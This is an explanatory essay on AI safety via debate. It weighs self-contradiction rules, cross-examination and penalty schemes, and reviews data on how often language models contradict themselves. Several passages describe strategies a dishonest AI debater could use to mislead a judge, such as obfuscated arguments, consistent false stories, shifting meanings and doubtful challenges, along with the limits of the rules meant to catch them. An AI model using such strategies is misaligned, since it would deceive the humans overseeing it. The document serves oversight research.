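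The judge can't reject arguments for being long either, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano drew an honest argument about physics as a tree, and less than half of it contained about 30 claims. On the smallest claims, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities was 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were using, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

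Checking steps at random is slow. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, it takes about 2,300 random checks, allowing repeats, to have a 90% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that it could verify with that power. This reduces debate from NEXP, which cross-examination seemed to offer, to the much weaker complexity class MA, the problems for which a system can write out a proof of manageable length and a judge with random numbers can check it.

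### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The protocols of 2025 and 2026 counter obfuscated arguments by restricting which arguments a debater can rely on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that most published papers support some statistical assumption. One debater, Alice, states which papers support the assumption. Her opponent, Bob, can either dispute one of them or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

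If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim and the true share is no more than half, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from those she counts as supporting, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false report. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

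| What Alice's argument needs | False sub-claims that could overturn it | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 17 | At least 26% |
| A majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 1 | 2% or more |
| All 99 sub-claims | 1 | 1% or more |

The protocol's measure of this is fractional block sensitivity, which is about 4 in the first row and 50 in the second. If it is at most 4 in every round, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a falsehood after three rounds, and 293 separate debates would give him a 99% chance of reaching one at least once. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ sub-claims, or almost a million.

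Both protocols assume the problem has a stable decomposition, meaning it breaks down into sub-claims in a way that a few small errors can't overturn. The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's. The 2026 protocol guarantees honesty on each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

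The assumption excludes the RSA example, where one false step is enough to ruin the argument. It also excludes any long proof that depends on every step, even if the proof is correct, unless someone can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and assumes nothing about how they reach their answers.

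These guarantees don't replace cross-examination, because they assume each sub-claim is a question with one correct answer and so don't cover a debater who changes what the sub-claim means. A debate in ordinary language would need protection against such changes as well as the problem the guarantees address.

### What the rule stops and what it leaves alone

The results depend on the honest debater being able to predict its opponent's answers, or at least hear them before choosing a branch.

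| What the dishonest debater does | Effect of a self-contradiction rule with cross-examination |
|---|---|
| Switches between two readings that one question can separate | Stops it |
| Has its copies answer at random | Stops it, if the opponent can repeat the question |
| Refuses to accept C, then openly uses it | Stops it, if the judge treats the refusal as binding |
| Relies on C without stating it | Makes it costlier |
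| Explains each vague term with another | Makes it costlier |
| Tries to guess the branch | Makes it costlier, and stops it if the answer comes before the choice of branch |
| Tells a consistent false story | Helps only if the opponent can find a false step and the judge can check it |
| Loops or stalls | Leaves it alone |
| Makes an obfuscated argument | Leaves it alone |

A debater that tells a consistent false story or makes an obfuscated argument doesn't need to adapt locally, because it can give the same answers in every branch. Training under the rule would therefore encourage dishonest debaters to use these strategies. Contradictions could become rare while judges still chose the wrong answer just as often, so developers would have to measure judges' accuracy as well as how often debaters contradict themselves.

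## What an automatic loss costs an honest debater

A self-contradiction rule can also penalize honest debaters, because people and language models contradict themselves without trying to deceive anyone. If a single contradiction loses the debate, an opponent who is wrong can win just by asking enough questions.

### How honest answers come to conflict

Sometimes the question causes the inconsistency. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 270 real users' questions to five models, ten times each. One user had asked whether HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, makes a site safe. In one run, Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain. In another, it insisted that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Automated graders gave both answers at least 9 out of 10. Someone who knows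 the subject might attribute the difference to how strictly each answer used "guarantee", but a judge who doesn't know it would see a plain contradiction.

Words can also change meaning within a sound argument. One reader of the OpenAI proposal imagined an honest debater who says x is 2 in one place and 4 in another because the argument squares it in between. The context would probably make this clear, but an opponent could leave it out by quoting only the two values.

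Language models also vary at random from run to run. Kim and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted the answers as consistent if, on average, they supported one another more than they conflicted. GPT 5.5 passed on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The remaining 3% to 8% only roughly measure how often these models contradict themselves, because a question may pass despite one conflicting answer in ten, and some questions fail because of answers that differ only in detail. Llama 4, which gave the worst answers, was the most consistent model at 97.4%.

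Models are usually less consistent when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. In one comparison in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the small model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with equivalent wordings. Even when models always chose the most probable next word, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

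In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly older or small models on paraphrases, also without deliberate randomness. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting results, although overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. The results for factual questions could overstate how often a debater would contradict itself, because a model counted as inconsistent if it answered one wording and declined another. They could also understate it, because two different wrong answers counted as the same result even though they might contradict each other.

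Newer models may be more consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models answered 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu consistently across 30 runs of each prompt and five reformulations of each question. But a model that is consistent on average can still be very unstable on a few questions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run of a question about being disconnected, one of the most variable cases in the dataset.

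An honest debater may also change its mind. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.1 abandoned the correct answer 23.4% of the time, and the rates across the seven models tested ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. When GPT-5.1 was told that it had written the argument in an earlier session, its rate rose to 30.4%. Cross-examination puts a debater in a similar position by confronting it with its own earlier words.

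Longer discussions can change more answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the models instead read about political topics, they changed position in 13.5% and 18.4% of cases. People disagree on these questions, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. But it means a debater late in a long debate may honestly disagree with a copy of itself saved at the start.

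### Fifty questions at a 2% error rate

None of these measurements gives the chance that an honest debater's answer will appear to contradict something else it has said. If that chance were 2%, an honest debater would get through 50 questions without an apparent contradiction only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the time, and would lose the other 64% of its debates under an automatic rule.

An opponent could collect fifty answers with only five questions, because the OpenAI rules let it put the same question to about ten copies of the debater and quote whichever answer it liked. A simple remedy is to show the judge how all ten copies answered. The judge can then treat one conflicting answer in ten as random variation, and can see from an even split that the debater had no settled meaning. Counting answers won't help if a badly worded question misleads all ten copies in the same way.

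The rule could also require several contradictions before a debater loses, or compare how often the two debaters contradict themselves. The following figures assume that a dishonest debater contradicts itself on 10% of questions, and that each debater answers 50 questions.

| A debater loses if it has... | Honest debater loses | Dishonest debater loses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 contradiction | 64% | 99.5% |
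| At least 2 | 26% | 97% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 89% |
| At least 4 | 1.8% | 75% |
| More than its opponent | 2% | 94% |
| At least 3 more than its opponent | 0.1% | 73% |

Under the first four rules, but not the last two, both debaters can meet the condition in the same debate, and the judge would then need another way to decide.

Comparing how often the two debaters contradict themselves also allows for subjects that are hard to put into words. If an honest debater's contradiction rate rose to 6% in such a subject, a limit of four contradictions would make it lose 35% of the time. A comparison would be more lenient as long as the opponent's rate rose too. But a comparison works badly against a debater that tells one false story and never contradicts itself. Against such an opponent, the honest debater would have more contradictions in 64% of debates, and at least three more in 8%.

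All these figures assume that answers are independent, which is unlikely. Suppose that an honest debater misunderstands an important term in one debate out of ten, and contradicts itself on 20% of questions in those debates and never otherwise. Its average rate is still 2%. If a single contradiction loses the debate, it would now lose about 10% of debates instead of 64%. With a limit of four, it would also lose about 10%, instead of 1.8%, because its contradictions are concentrated in a few debates. A rate measured on ordinary questions could also be much too low, because the opponent chooses the questions and will look for ones that are likely to confuse an honest debater.

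### Doubtful challenges and irrelevant questions

In the version for teams of two, repeating the test on fresh copies would make a baseless challenge unlikely to succeed, but a debater who expects to lose could still gain from a doubtful one. If a successful challenge wins the debate and a failed one loses it, a debater with a 10% chance of winning should challenge whenever the challenge has more than a 10% chance of success, and one with a 90% chance of winning only when it has more than a 90% chance. The dishonest debater will usually be the one less likely to win, so the rule encourages its doubtful challenges and discourages the honest debater's good ones.

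The Nyāya penalty for a false accusation has the same weakness, since the threat of losing does not deter a debater who already expects to lose. A fixed stake would work better. Suppose a successful challenge adds one point to the debater's training score, a failed one subtracts four, and neither decides the debate. A challenge is then worth making only if it has more than an 80% chance of success, whoever is ahead.

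Limiting the number of challenges would also protect honest debaters. If each answer has a 2% chance of producing an apparent contradiction, five answers will produce at least one in about 10% of debates. An honest questioner who can predict its opponent's answers may need only one or two questions, so the limit would barely affect it. But a dishonest questioner may also be able to predict where an honest debater will slip.

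Each team needs its own limit on challenges. If the two teams shared a single challenge, a dishonest team would have good reason to use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

In the variant with yes-or-no questions, a challenger could win by asking something so obscure and unrelated to the debate that two honest people would probably answer it differently. One reader of the proposal had in mind elaborate versions of the question of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. Members of an honest team could easily disagree about that, and their disagreement would have no bearing on a debate about icebergs.

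A relevance test could require the challenger to write down in advance which of its opponent's claims each answer would defeat. In the iceberg debate, the answer "only the ice" defeats the claim that the water spills, and "the ice and the air" defeats the claim that the iceberg sinks. No answer about the tree defeats either claim. The copies must not see what the challenger has written, or they could work out which answer was safer. Relevance should be settled before they answer, because a debater who has already contradicted itself will tend to argue that the point was irrelevant.

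This test adds to the judge's work, since the judge must decide whether an answer would defeat a claim. If the debaters disagree about that, they may need another round to settle it.

### Debates in which judges set the penalty

In the 2023 experiments for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges decided how much a lie should count. The debaters and judges were 19 people from New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions, and gave a probability for each answer after every round. Continuing the debate slightly lowered the judge's score.

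Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 human debates. They were right in 74% of 96 "consultancies", in which a single expert was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The team estimated that the best possible result was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

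Under the original rule, a debater caught in a lie must lose. The rule is based on the assumption that a debater playing as well as possible never needs to lie. The team dropped it because their debaters did not play that well. An honest debater could misread the story, and judges could not always tell whether someone had lied. The team also wanted to see what customs would develop without the rule.

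Judges usually voted strongly against anyone they had caught in an obvious lie, even though nobody had told them to. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. Some honest debaters made mistakes, and dishonest debaters sometimes persuaded the judge that an honest opponent had lied. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong (about two of 24), the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. This figure leaves out honest debaters who said something false and still won, so it does not show how many would have lost under an automatic-loss rule.

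The team expected penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improved. That seems reasonable for mistakes like misreading a story, but it is less clear for disputes about meaning, where a more skilful dishonest debater might also be better at making an honest statement look like a lie.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) give some reason for this concern in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of them, the researchers changed how one side argued by making its speeches longer, adding jargon or fallacies, or giving more weight to information introduced early. Then 369 people each read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

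The four rhetorical changes that Liu and colleagues tested moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only the altered debates that shifted at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. They did not test a penalty for contradictions, but a judge who gives too much weight to jargon may also believe a confident, false charge of contradiction.

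### What debaters learn from losing

The OpenAI team worried that judging might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. An automatic loss has this problem when opponents ask many questions. A debater with an independent 10% chance of contradicting itself on each of 50 questions has a 99.5% chance of doing so at least once. Reducing the rate to 9% lowers that chance only to 99.1%, and halving it to 5% lowers the chance only to 92%.

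One reader of the proposal replied that the more dishonest of two debaters will tend to be caught first, so ending the debate there lets the less dishonest one win more often. Suppose two debaters each answer one question per round, with contradiction rates of 10% and 5%. Leaving aside rounds in which both contradict themselves, the debater with the higher rate does so first about 68% of the time. With rates of 10% and 9%, that falls to about 53%, and it would take roughly 1,200 debates to distinguish this clearly from an even chance. Training may well include that many debates, so the reply has some force, although the signal for a small improvement is weak.

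Ending the debate at the first contradiction is hard on honest debaters. A debater who contradicts itself in 2% of its answers would lose about 16% of debates against an opponent who does so in 10%. It would lose only 2% of debates if the judge waited until each debater had given all 50 answers and then compared their totals.

The reply also depends on what judges reward. If they award a win for any correct objection, debaters may learn to look for trivial slips instead of important falsehoods. Honest debaters might learn to qualify every statement until it is too vague to contradict, which would use up their 250 characters and tell the judge less. They would also have good reason never to admit that they had changed their minds.

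### How courts treat an inconsistent witness

Courts rarely treat a contradiction as decisive by itself. A lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement that conflicts with their testimony, which may make the witness much less believable. In US federal courts, the witness normally has a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement. The judge or jury then decides how much of the testimony to accept.

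The maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". Courts that still use it generally tell jurors that they may, but don't have to, disbelieve all the testimony of a witness who deliberately lied about something important. Common-law courts also tend to restrict outside evidence that contradicts a witness only on a side issue, which serves much the same purpose as a relevance test in debate.

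The comparison with a witness is imperfect because a witness may have forgotten an earlier statement, while an AI debater can usually reread the transcript. A mistaken judgement about honesty also does more damage in a debate between two answers, because a judge who disbelieves one debater usually accepts the other's answer, while a court that disbelieves a witness can still use any other evidence it has.

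*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that critics of adversarial trials complain of "trial by ambush", in which one side hides evidence so that the other cannot prepare. Cross-examination in AI debate depends on a similar surprise. Giving the live debater a chance to explain afterwards would preserve the surprise and let an honest debater clear up a misunderstanding.

### Penalising hidden changes more than open ones

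A fairer rule could distinguish between a change that a debater announces and one that its opponent has to uncover. It might work like this:

1. A debater may correct or withdraw a statement at any time, at a small cost. As in Krabbe's rules, it also loses any claims that depended on that statement.
2. The transcript records the change, and the opponent may go back and choose a different branch because of it.
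3. If the opponent uncovers a relevant conflict that the debater has not announced, the debater may explain it. If the explanation fails, the debater must give up one of the conflicting statements and pay a larger penalty.

Suppose a debate is worth 100 points, and a debater loses 1 point for an open correction and 10 for a hidden change that the opponent finds. Leaving aside the value of the claims it would lose, a debater that notices a conflict in its statements should announce it if the opponent has more than a 10% chance of finding it. If the chance is only 5%, the larger penalty would have to be more than 20 times the smaller one to make announcing worthwhile.

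An honest debater with a 2% rate would average one apparent contradiction in 50 answers and lose at most 10 points for it. A dishonest debater with a 10% rate would lose about 50. If the dishonest debater reduced its rate to 9%, it would save 5 points per debate, so it would have a reason to improve even while it was still far from honest. Under an automatic loss, the same improvement would reduce its chance of breaking the rule by only 0.4 percentage points.

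To stop a dishonest debater from making endless corrections, the penalty could start at one point and double each time. Seven corrections would then lose the debater 127 points in total, more than the debate is worth. But the fifth correction alone would lose 16 points. If the penalty for a hidden change stayed at 10, the debater would do better to hide that change than to admit it, so the penalty for hidden changes would have to rise as well.

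If a debater says that an argument changed its mind, the system could test this claim by showing the argument to copies saved beforehand, without revealing which branch followed. If the copies change their answers in the same way, the argument was probably enough to explain the change. If most of them keep the old answer, the live debater may have been adapting to the branch. The test would not show whether the new answer was correct, since the models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested often gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument. The judge could excuse the change but would still need a reason to believe the new answer.
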